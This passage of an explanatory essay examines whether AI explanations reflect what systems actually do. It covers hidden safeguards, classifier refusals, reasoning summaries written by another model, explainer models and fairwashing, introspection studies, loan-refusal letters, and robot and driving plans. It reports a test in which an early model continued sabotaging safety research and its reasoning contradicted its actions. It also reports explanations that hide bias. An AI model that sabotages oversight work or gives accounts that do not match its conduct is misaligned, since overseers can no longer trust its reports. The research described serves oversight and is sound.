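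Some critics also objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the safeguard visible does not address this objection. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, instead accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep other developers from using the model for frontier work, and treated the secrecy as the serious mistake.

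Anthropic's practical argument has some merit. A visible gate lets anyone probing it see whether each attempt triggered it, and the company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new version. But researchers whose ordinary work set off the hidden safeguard could not notice and report the mistake, as they could with a visible gate. The claim of very few false positives would have rested on Anthropic's measurements alone.

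With the hidden version, most of the ways a user might look for an explanation also fail. The model label would have been accurate because Fable 5 did write the answer, so an outside test of which model had answered would have been of limited use. The launch announcement listed only the gates for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It also said that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in sessions without a fallback. Sessions weakened by the hidden safeguard would also have had no fallback.

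Fable's own explanation would have been unreliable too. A steering vector changes the numbers inside a model, so it may not leave any text that the model could cite. The user would have seen a mediocre answer with several possible causes, such as an unclear question, bad luck or a limit of the model's ability.

Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to behave, tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguard worked against that instruction without any change to the constitution. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could make hidden changes like this to a product for a small group of users, or one person, and withdraw them quickly, so outsiders would find them very hard to detect. It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes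 of this kind and publish a "system spec" for the whole deployed system as well as for the model.

A pledge would at least give employees a clear standard to hold the company to. Forethought admits that the protection is weak until third parties can verify it. The June case became public because Anthropic disclosed it, so it can't show how common undisclosed cases are.

### Why a chatbot may invent a reason for a refusal

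Users tend to call every unanswered request a refusal, whether the language model learned to refuse it during training or a separate classifier blocked it. *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, a guide from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), distinguishes these two processes. In a trained refusal, the chat model is the executing model, so its explanation concerns its own output, though it may still be unfaithful. When a separate classifier stops the request, the chat model is in the same position as one asked about a blocked picture, because another system made the decision.

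The user with the PDF might now ask Opus why Fable didn't answer. Opus has the file and the conversation, so it can offer the most dangerous-sounding passage as the reason, and it may be right. But nothing in the documentation indicates that the classifier sends Opus its assessment of the text. Opus 4.8 also came out before Fable 5, so it is unlikely to have learned about Fable's gates in training. An answer such as "I can't help with toxicology" would sound sensible but would attribute a classifier's decision to the model's own principles.

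Telling the chat model why the gate fired would help a good deal. The marker in the developer's record contains the category, and developers have to send the marker back with the conversation. But Anthropic says this is for checking the blocks of reasoning on either side, and does not say that the model can read the category. Even if the model can, "bio" would tell it only the subject, not which passage set off the gate.

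Grok's conflicting accounts of its suspension made the news, and Musk contradicted them. Ordinary blocked requests don't get that scrutiny, so a made-up reason for blocking one would probably go unnoticed.

A related problem with OpenAI's products is that users may not realise a different model has answered. GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The following month, OpenAI began testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model. After complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But a user has to suspect a switch before asking, and the chat model can answer correctly only if the software has given it the active model's name. Anthropic's notice avoids both problems because the software around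 the model produces it.

An explanation also gives the user little help in challenging the decision. The University of Chicago reports that a study of the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools found that few explained how to appeal a moderation decision. Anthropic invites users to report wrongly blocked requests and lets some professionals apply for looser safeguards. The company may use the reports to improve its classifiers, but this falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense because nobody has to justify the particular block to the person who reported it.

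### Reasoning summaries written by a second model

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reasoning shown to readers of its models' output is a summary written by a different model, and the model that did the reasoning never receives that summary. No setting gives developers the original text. When a product displays the summary, it still looks like the most direct explanation available, because the executing model seems to be working through the problem in front of the reader.

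For Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the API returns a summary of the model's reasoning by default. For newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, it returns an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. In September 2024, OpenAI similarly showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary of the reasoning from o1, its first reasoning model, and withheld the raw text.

Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. One concern is that competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and the gates on Fable and Opus 5 block requests for that reasoning. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" still go through. Users can therefore get the model's account after the fact, or another model's summary, but they can't see the reasoning text they would need to check either one.

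Anthropic's documentation includes an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its reasoning lists three divisions, with remainders of 147, 21 and 0, and concludes that the answer is 21. Anyone can redo the divisions, so the summary is good proof that the answer is correct, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude found it. Claude could have recalled the answer or tried another method first, and the summary might look the same.

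The summary can differ from the original reasoning in ways a reader can't detect. Anthropic says summarisation preserves the key ideas, but the documentation gives no error rate. Amazon Web Services warns in *Extended thinking* that the instructions given to the summarising model may change. If the displayed reasoning becomes more cautious from one month to the next, the cause may be the summariser rather than the model that answers.

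A model's original reasoning can also differ from what it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 by placing it partway through a task in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. The model continued the sabotage 14% of the time. When it did so and the prepared history included reasoning, its reasoning and output disagreed 69% of the time. These situations were artificial and designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do show that even an accurate summary of a model's reasoning could mislead, because the reasoning may not match the action.

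Some reasoning may be too strange to summarise faithfully. Anthropic found that during training on a card puzzle, the model's text gradually turned into invented jargon, symbols and emojis, usually returning to normal language just before it replied. This was an extreme case, but any summariser that turned such text into clear prose would have to guess at parts of it or leave them out, and the result would look more orderly than the original.

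A summary of a model's reasoning is better evidence of what the reasoning contained than of what it lacked. If the summary mentions the user's budget, the reasoning probably did too. If it doesn't mention a safety rule, the rule may still have come up in the reasoning, or it may have influenced the answer without appearing in any text. Developers can use their bill to estimate roughly how much the summary leaves out, because they pay for every token (a word or piece of a word) of the original reasoning and not for the tokens in the summary. A few lines of summary for thousands of billed tokens must leave out nearly all of the text.

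The API returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each answer, and the developer sends that copy back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, but developers can't, so they would need Anthropic's help to compare a summary with the original.

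## Experiments on whether one model can explain another

Using a second model to summarise a first model's reasoning is a recent version of an older design. Long before chatbots, researchers were building separate models to explain "black boxes", models that are too complicated for people to follow or that their owners keep secret. The same researchers have argued for years over whether people should trust these explanations, and much of that argument also applies to compound systems.

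### The argument against separate explainers

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If a simple model gave the same output as the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explainer that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and someone reading a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

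The argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as that a smaller loan would have been approved, can be completely true without describing how the black box decides other applications.

Rudin's other objection is harder to answer: an explainer can match almost every output of the black box while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match the predictions of one that doesn't. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's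 "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for descriptions of the actual computation.

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read in the first place. For predicting new arrests, three rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. But Rudin makes this case mainly for tables of meaningful data, and accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Nobody has a model that simple that can generate images, so compound systems will need some other kind of explanation.

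### Innocent explanations for a biased model

Rudin was mostly concerned with honest mistakes. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company could use the same gap on purpose. The paper defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value.

The researchers first trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. They then imagined that a company using the forest had to explain its predictions after a group of people complained. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searched for lists of if-then rules, penalising each list for disagreeing with the forest, for treating men and women differently and for length.

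The best list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of the people in the group, but its gap between men and women was only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the list. On data about reoffending, the best list cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the black box only 74.8% of the time, and such low agreement might make an auditor suspicious.

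Explaining decisions one at a time was even easier. For every rejected woman in the census test, the algorithm could find a rule list that reached the same decision and showed no gap among similar people, so the explanation she received would have made the system look fair.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found on four datasets that testing such a list on people it wasn't designed for mostly failed to expose it. The misleading explanations agreed with the black box about as well on new people, and they also fitted other black boxes that they hadn't been built for. The researchers concluded that agreement scores alone are not a workable way to detect fairwashing.

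### What a separate explainer has going for it

One reply is that agreement is a weak test and that changing the input, as in an erasure test, is better. In the census example, an auditor could change only a person's recorded sex and see whether the forest's prediction changes. The auditor would need access to the forest, which the company may refuse.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), one language model investigates another by editing its prompts and measuring how its answers change. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered that a line of code would pick a random number between 2 and 9, when the number could be as high as 11. The investigating model suggested that the variable names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 answers with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the variables were named "a" and "b".

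The investigating model needed no access to Gemma's internals, and its explanation is better supported than Gemma's own would be. A full investigation costs about $1–2. But Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and they treat only the measured results of the edits as ground truth.

Defenders of separate explainers also point out that an outside explainer can be independent of the system it explains. A model that explains itself may have learned in training to give reasons that people like, whereas a regulator could choose an explainer with no stake in the result. But in the fairwashing experiments, the company chose the explainer. Independence helps only if someone other than the company chooses the explainer or checks its work, and if the company can show, through technical proofs, that the explanation concerns the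 model it actually runs.

### How much an explanation helps someone predict the model

If a model's stated reasons are its real ones, they should help an observer predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model first answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a similar patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two details, such as age. A second model predicts what the first will answer about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

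Their measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% of the time with them. The gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. Dividing by the original error rate accounts for how much room there was to improve. A rise from 40% to 46% is also six points, but it gives a gain of only 0.10. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

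The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, most of them about health or business and one about moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictor models. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy.

Some explanations did the opposite. Among the ten models for which the paper lists rates, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The first explanation gave readers no reason to think that sex mattered.

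That case, which looks like a hidden bias, wasn't typical. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or job changed, but not when their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words. Random variation explains only part of the shortfall. The measured gain for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was 35.6%, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer could have reached 77.8%.

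In the part of the study most useful for compound systems, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had the question and the answer but no information about how the first model had reached it, which is roughly a chat model's position when it explains a picture.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
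|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models explained themselves better than other models did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, which is information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. But the other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain. Given the question and the answer, another capable model could therefore guess most of what made these explanations useful.

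Explaining another model's output is probably easier in medicine than in art. Two models that have read the same textbooks will tend to agree on which symptoms point to heart disease, but they have no textbook to draw on for why Mount Rainier should be pale. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasoning.

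### Testing for privileged access

The advantage in the swap test was small. In a more direct test, researchers use the same examples to train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it must be using something that isn't in the examples.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict their own answers and each other's. The questions included whether the next number a model would write in a sequence was even, and what the second character of its reply would be. The models did poorly until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples. After training, Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted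 its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Training on more than 10,000 examples did little to improve one model's predictions of the other.

In another experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

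Later researchers disagree about what this study found. Mayne and colleagues cite it in support of privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues write that it found none when models had to say whether a hint had influenced them. The original study contains both results. Besides the simple tasks, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

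The hint task is closer to what users want to know, since many would like to know whether a model agreed with them because they were right or because they pushed it. Few people need a model to predict the second character of its output.

### Models trained to describe their own computations

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and particular patterns in those numbers tend to appear with particular subjects, such as the names of cities. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took such patterns from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained several models to describe what each pattern responds to. A judge model then compared the models' descriptions with existing ones.

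| Explaining model | Score out of 100 for describing Llama-3.1-8B's patterns |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with extra help in translating the numbers | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that help | 63.9 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training example | 58.5 |

Llama explained itself better than Qwen or the untranslated larger Llama explained it. Li and colleagues also report an advantage for self-explanation both in predicting the effect of changing the model's internal numbers and in predicting the effect of deleting part of its input.

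In the second row, an earlier relative did at least as well as the model itself, so the word "privileged" needs qualifying. The larger Llama also gained about ten points when the researchers first trained a component to convert the smaller model's numbers into the larger model's format. Similarity to the target seems to be what helps in this task. Close relatives already share the target's number format, while other models need training to convert it.

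*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the same concern about the whole method: one model may predict itself better than another does because of inherent differences between the two, not introspection. Binder and colleagues ran their test in both directions, which shows that general ability wasn't the cause. But it doesn't rule out that each model learns its own habits more easily.

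### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations it is trained on can become inaccurate during training. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer attached, recorded whether removing the suggestion changed the model's answer, and trained it to report this. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but it still drifted a little, so some of the recorded reports no longer described it.

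When the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time, although one would expect it to repeat the old reports. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit and 63% for saying whether a user's stated role affected a refusal. The researchers call this introspective coupling. They checked that the new behaviour wasn't simply easier for any outside model to learn.

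The effect disappeared without the penalty for drifting. With the penalty, changes to the model's internal numbers that shifted its answer also tended to shift its report (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it). This suggests that the model had learned to produce its report partly from the same computation as its answer. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of itself in any richer sense, and they found that examples from a similar model could sometimes produce the effect too.

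Two separate models have no comparable link. When a provider updates its image model, nothing changes the chat model's explanations to match unless someone retrains the chat model or rewrites its instructions.

### The contrary result of August 2026

Karvonen and colleagues ran the two-model test on a much broader range of behaviour. Their questions came from investigations like the one into Gemma's coding mistake, and most of the prompts were real conversations between users and chatbots. A model was given a full conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter a particular behaviour. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made each change and sampled new responses.

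Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to answer questions about themselves and about each other, with 23,944 examples in each case. On more than a thousand new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and could only read the conversation, did about as well or slightly better. In a related test, three tools for reading a model's internal numbers gave no improvement over the conversation alone.

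| Study | What the model had to report | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, simple tasks | A small feature of an answer not yet written | Another model trained on the same examples | Model itself ahead, 48.5% to 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues, hints | Whether pressure or a hint would change its answer | Another model trained on the same examples | No advantage, 74.5% to 76.5% |
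| Li and colleagues | What its internal patterns respond to | Other models trained on the same descriptions | Model itself and its close relatives ahead |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its reasons for a classification, with no special training | Explanations by other model families | Model itself ahead by 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether a change to the prompt would alter its behaviour | Another model trained on the same examples | No advantage |

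Differences in what the outsider could see explain much of the conflict. The second character of an unwritten answer depends on the exact word the model is about to choose. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work this out by privately simulating its answer, which an outsider can't do. The model and its relatives also have an advantage in reading its internal patterns, which come in a format they already use. In the August experiment, by contrast, both models could see the whole conversation, and the causes were mostly in the wording of the prompt. An outsider can also learn from examples whether a model tends to give in under pressure.

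This doesn't account for everything. Li and colleagues found an advantage on a task about removing hints, a narrow version of the August task, and Karvonen and colleagues say Li's team used the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may take far more examples to appear on a broad task, because both models first have to learn what the target is generally like. Training on many more examples would test the second possibility, but nobody seems to have done this yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, still lists privileged access as a hypothesis.

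So far, there is good evidence that models have privileged access to small facts about their next output or internal numbers, but only weak evidence that they have it to the reasons for their behaviour, which is what users usually ask about. This dispute matters less for compound systems, because even the most favourable results are about a model describing itself. A chat model has no privileged access to an image model, and it usually hasn't learned from thousands of examples of the image model's behaviour either.

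If a model with the right training can explain another model as well as that model explains itself, as the August result suggests, a provider could train its chat model on experiments with its image model, and the chat model's explanations might improve a good deal. That remains a guess, because these studies tested only language models.

### Putting a credit refusal into words

Many businesses face a simpler version of the problem. For example, a conventional classifier decides whether to grant a loan, and a language model writes the letter telling the applicant why. Where the law entitles applicants to an explanation, this letter may be most of what they receive.

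Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested a typical chain. A random forest estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay. A method called SHAP then scores each fact about the applicant by how far it pushed the estimate up or down, averaged over all combinations of the other facts. A language model receives the three most influential facts with their scores, the applicant's profile and the averages for approved applicants, and turns them into prose. One letter to an applicant, based on German loan data from the 1970s, gave the loan's length as the main problem, at 48 months against an average of about 18 for approved applicants.

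The letter writer has a numerical record of what influenced the decision, which is much more information than a chat model has when it explains a picture. It still makes mistakes, but anyone with the record can check them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares each narrative with the SHAP table for errors of rank (how important a fact was), sign (whether it helped or hurt) and value (what the applicant's figure was), and sends the corrections back to the model that wrote the narrative.

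Sign errors, where an explanation says a factor raised the risk when it lowered it or the reverse, are the most likely to hurt an applicant. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one fluent, suitably cautious explanation of a borrower's high risk. The explanation said the borrower's age, income and plan to use the loan for a business venture had raised the risk, but according to the numbers in the model's own prompt, all three had lowered it. Of the explanation's four checkable statements, only the one about home ownership got the direction right, and the size of the loan wasn't mentioned. The borrower would have worried about the wrong things, though a single worked case gives no error rate.

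Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such problems on a larger scale. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, covering credit, jobs and education, and had five language models explain them. The forests had not used protected characteristics such as sex or race, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. For each case, they either included the person's protected characteristics, left them out or changed one of them.

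The explanations differed between social groups in all four datasets. Some differences came from false but plausible statements. Certain facts about a person tended to trigger these statements, so they were more common in groups where those facts were more common. Other differences appeared when the prompt revealed the person's group. The language models then explained less to people from groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes, or described those people's cases more negatively.

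In those cases the bias came from the explaining model. A company could check its forest thoroughly, find that it ignored sex and race, and still send women and men different kinds of letters. Using a more accurate language model removed the first kind of difference, and leaving out protected characteristics removed most of the second, but neither step was enough alone.

A letter that matches the SHAP numbers can still mislead, since the numbers only summarize the forest. The 2021 fairwashing paper cites earlier work in which researchers manipulated versions of SHAP to understate a model's unfairness. A language model that faithfully reported such numbers would make them easier to read but would still mislead the reader.

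### A true reason that doesn't help

Applicants usually want to know what they could change, and a correct explanation can fail to tell them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows this with systems that follow written rules, such as those for US public housing. One family in the test had too much in savings and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. But if the family spent the savings and applied again, they would still be refused because of the home.

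The rules determine whether giving one true reason is enough, so this can be checked before a model writes an explanation. Each independent reason for a refusal is a set of facts, and an explanation is useful only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from every set. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so neither reason alone could have been enough. If all the reasons had shared a changeable fact, mentioning that fact would have been enough.

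Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven rule systems. Among explanations of refusals with several possible reasons, 17,859 gave at least one reason completely, but in 37% of those, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the decision. The five most advanced models did much better, giving usable explanations for 92% to 99% of these refusals, though most of the reasoning models tested fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons. The tests used sampled combinations of facts, not real applicants, so the figures don't show how many people receive unusable explanations. They also overstate the models' performance, because an explanation counted as usable if some change to the facts it mentioned would reverse the decision, even if it didn't say which change.

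Checking whether the stated reasons were true distinguished bad explanations from good ones about as well as tossing a coin. When Arunkumar V asked a language model to judge whether the reasons were correct, it passed nearly every explanation, but a strong judge could spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking the model writing the explanation to list every rule behind the refusal helped every open model that had room to improve.

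## Experiments that alter the plan and watch the action

An AI agent's plan comes before its action, so researchers can erase the plan, garble it or swap it for another while keeping everything else the same. If the plan governs the action, the action should change. This test doesn't work on explanations written afterward, such as a letter explaining a refusal or an agent's report on finished work, because rewriting them can't change what has already happened.

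An unchanged action is hard to interpret. Suppose a driving model writes "turn left" and still turns left after a researcher deletes the sentence. The sentence may have had no influence, or the camera images may have been enough to produce the same turn without it. Replacing the sentence with "turn right" is a tougher test because the text then conflicts with the images. Robots also move a little differently on every run, so researchers need to know how much the action varies with the same plan.

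### How an action generator learns to ignore its planner

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one common design, a large vision-language model makes the plan, and a smaller network, the action expert, generates the movements. The plan may be a sentence, a sketched path or a list of positions for a robot arm to reach.

The action expert usually has access to both the plan and the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction. During training it learns to copy recorded demonstrations, and in each recording the images, the instruction and the plan all correspond to the same movement. An expert that uses only the images can copy the recordings about as well as one that follows the plan, so training does little to make it use the plan.

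In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing robot model, π0.5, so that its vision-language model wrote a series of waypoints. Each waypoint gave a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and the number of steps to get there. A separate action expert, with 300 million parameters, generated the movements between waypoints.

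The researchers then erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position. Taken literally, the plan now told the arm to stay where it was. They kept the images, the instruction and the action expert's random noise the same, and compared the change in movement with the change that fresh noise would cause:

sensitivity = (median change in action after altering the plan) / (median change in action after redrawing the noise)

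Erasing the target gave a sensitivity of 0.6%. The action expert responded more to its other inputs: 281% for swapping the main camera image, 158% for changing the instruction, and 19% for adding four steps to the waypoint's duration. The researchers also erased every target throughout 500 trials of long simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robotics benchmark, and the success rate stayed at 91.0%.

Someone reading these waypoints would have learned a little about the robot's timing and almost nothing about why the arm went where it did. The arm may still have moved roughly along the waypoints, since the planner and the action expert used the same images. If so, comparing the plan with the movement would have made the plan look like a good explanation.

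The plans were also slow to produce. On a physical two-armed robot, a planner that wrote each waypoint one value at a time took 1,094 milliseconds to generate a plan for about half a second of movement, and the arms were idle 71% of the time. Writing a whole waypoint at once cut the planning time to 125 milliseconds and changed the success rate only slightly.

### A robot that depended on the plan too much

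Xie and colleagues tried an obvious fix, feeding the target directly into every layer of the action expert. Without any restrictions, this raised sensitivity to the target to 348%, but the robot succeeded in only 15% of trials.

The problem came from training, where the distance from the arm's current position to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements the expert is learning to produce. The expert could therefore do well by splitting that distance into steps, with little use of the camera. In the trials, where every failure was a timeout, it relied too heavily on the planner's target and made too few corrections based on what the camera showed.

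The researchers' redesign kept the direct route but let the target influence only the early stage of generating a movement, when its rough direction takes shape, and not the final refinement. During training, they also added random noise to the target and removed the target 15% of the time, so the expert still needed the images.

| How the action expert receives the target | Sensitivity to erasing it | Response to images, compared with the first version | Task success | Success lost by erasing the target |
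|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside its other inputs | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Directly into every layer, without limits | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Directly into every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The middle row is the reason sensitivity alone doesn't prove that a robot uses its plan correctly. A high figure shows only that the movements change when the target changes, and the change can be for the worse. That version also lost the most success when the researchers erased the target, so even the last column can mislead without the success rate beside it. (It used the slower planner as well, but that planner succeeded in 92.2% of these tasks with the original way of supplying the target, so it can't explain the collapse.)

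After the redesign, an explanation that cited the waypoint would have been partly right. The robot still succeeded about 89% of the time with the targets erased, so the images and the instruction were usually enough for it to complete the task.

These results come from one planner and one action expert. The researchers joined the two for this experiment and trained each version only once. They ran the erasure tests in simulation. On the physical robot, the redesigned version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, against 46 for the same planner without the redesign, a difference too small to rely on.

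### Driving models and their written reasoning

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about models that write out their reasoning before planning a car's path. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains a thousand recorded scenes of uncommon situations, such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. They chose these situations because on an empty straight road almost any reasoning would match the driving.

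The first test compared the steering and acceleration described in the text with those in the planned path. Across ten models, the two matched fully in only 3% to 50% of scenes. In one example, a model wrote that its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, then planned a path that went straight at the same speed.

The researchers then removed the reasoning from four models designed for driving and scored the resulting paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert.

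| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without it | How information may reach the path without passing through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | The path generator has direct access to the images |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | The path generator has direct access to the images |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | The actions may depend only weakly on the reasoning text before them |
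| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | The path comes from hidden reasoning, and a separate decoder writes the text |

All four changes are small, and three of the models did slightly better without their reasoning. OneVL differs because the researchers removed its hidden reasoning, not the words a person would read. Those words have no connection to the path. OneVL thus contains an explaining model separate from the executing one, although its output looks like a record of the model thinking before it acts.

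For the two Alpamayo models, Wagner and colleagues could also corrupt the text without disturbing the path generator. They made the text generation more random until the reasoning became nonsense. Agreement between the text and the path fell much more than the driving score did, and the paths stayed mostly sensible.

This is weaker evidence than the robot experiment in one respect, because the score measures how good a path is, not whether it changed, and two quite different paths can both earn a 4. The scores were also already low, since about 4 typically means a safe path that ignored the driving instruction, so removing the reasoning could lower them only so much. The recorded scenes also don't react to the car. The safest reading is that these four models could plan about as well without their reasoning, which already makes it harder to treat the reasoning as the cause of the driving.

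When the text and the path disagreed, the text was usually better. The researchers extracted the actions from the text and used a simple physical model of the car to turn them into a path, which improved the average score for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which drove best in the study and whose paths were better than their stated plans.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more trustworthy for auditing than people commonly assume, but that depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Good reasoning beside a bad path helps the auditor locate the fault, because it suggests that the error lies in generating the path. But an investigator who had only the text would find a sensible decision to avoid the closed lane and no hint of why the car drove into it.

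### Checking each action against the plan

If an action generator doesn't reliably follow its plan, another component can check the actions before the robot moves. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check to a robot model that writes a text plan and then generates the actions itself. In the paper's example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the generated actions would make the robot grasp the cream cheese.

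For each step of the plan, the system generates ten candidate action sequences and simulates the outcome of each. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then checks whether the simulated final image matches the text. To save time, the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The check raised success to between 94% and 97% on familiar tasks. On new tasks that combined skills the robot had already learned, it beat the other methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, success dropped to 45%, still more than 17 points ahead of the next-best method.

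Because of the check, the plan's text helps decide which candidate the robot carries out, even if it has no effect on the action generator. If the plan contained "cream cheese" instead, a different candidate would pass. The plan can therefore explain the outcome, but not the path the arm took or the way it gripped the can, because GPT-4o receives only the start of the task and the predicted end of the sequence.

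The method has practical limits too. GPT-4o makes mistakes about fine contact between gripper and object, and it can't choose a good sequence if the robot model doesn't generate one. All the tests took place in simulation, where the system could preview outcomes accurately. A robot in a kitchen would need a learned model of its surroundings to preview outcomes, and errors in that model would weaken the check.

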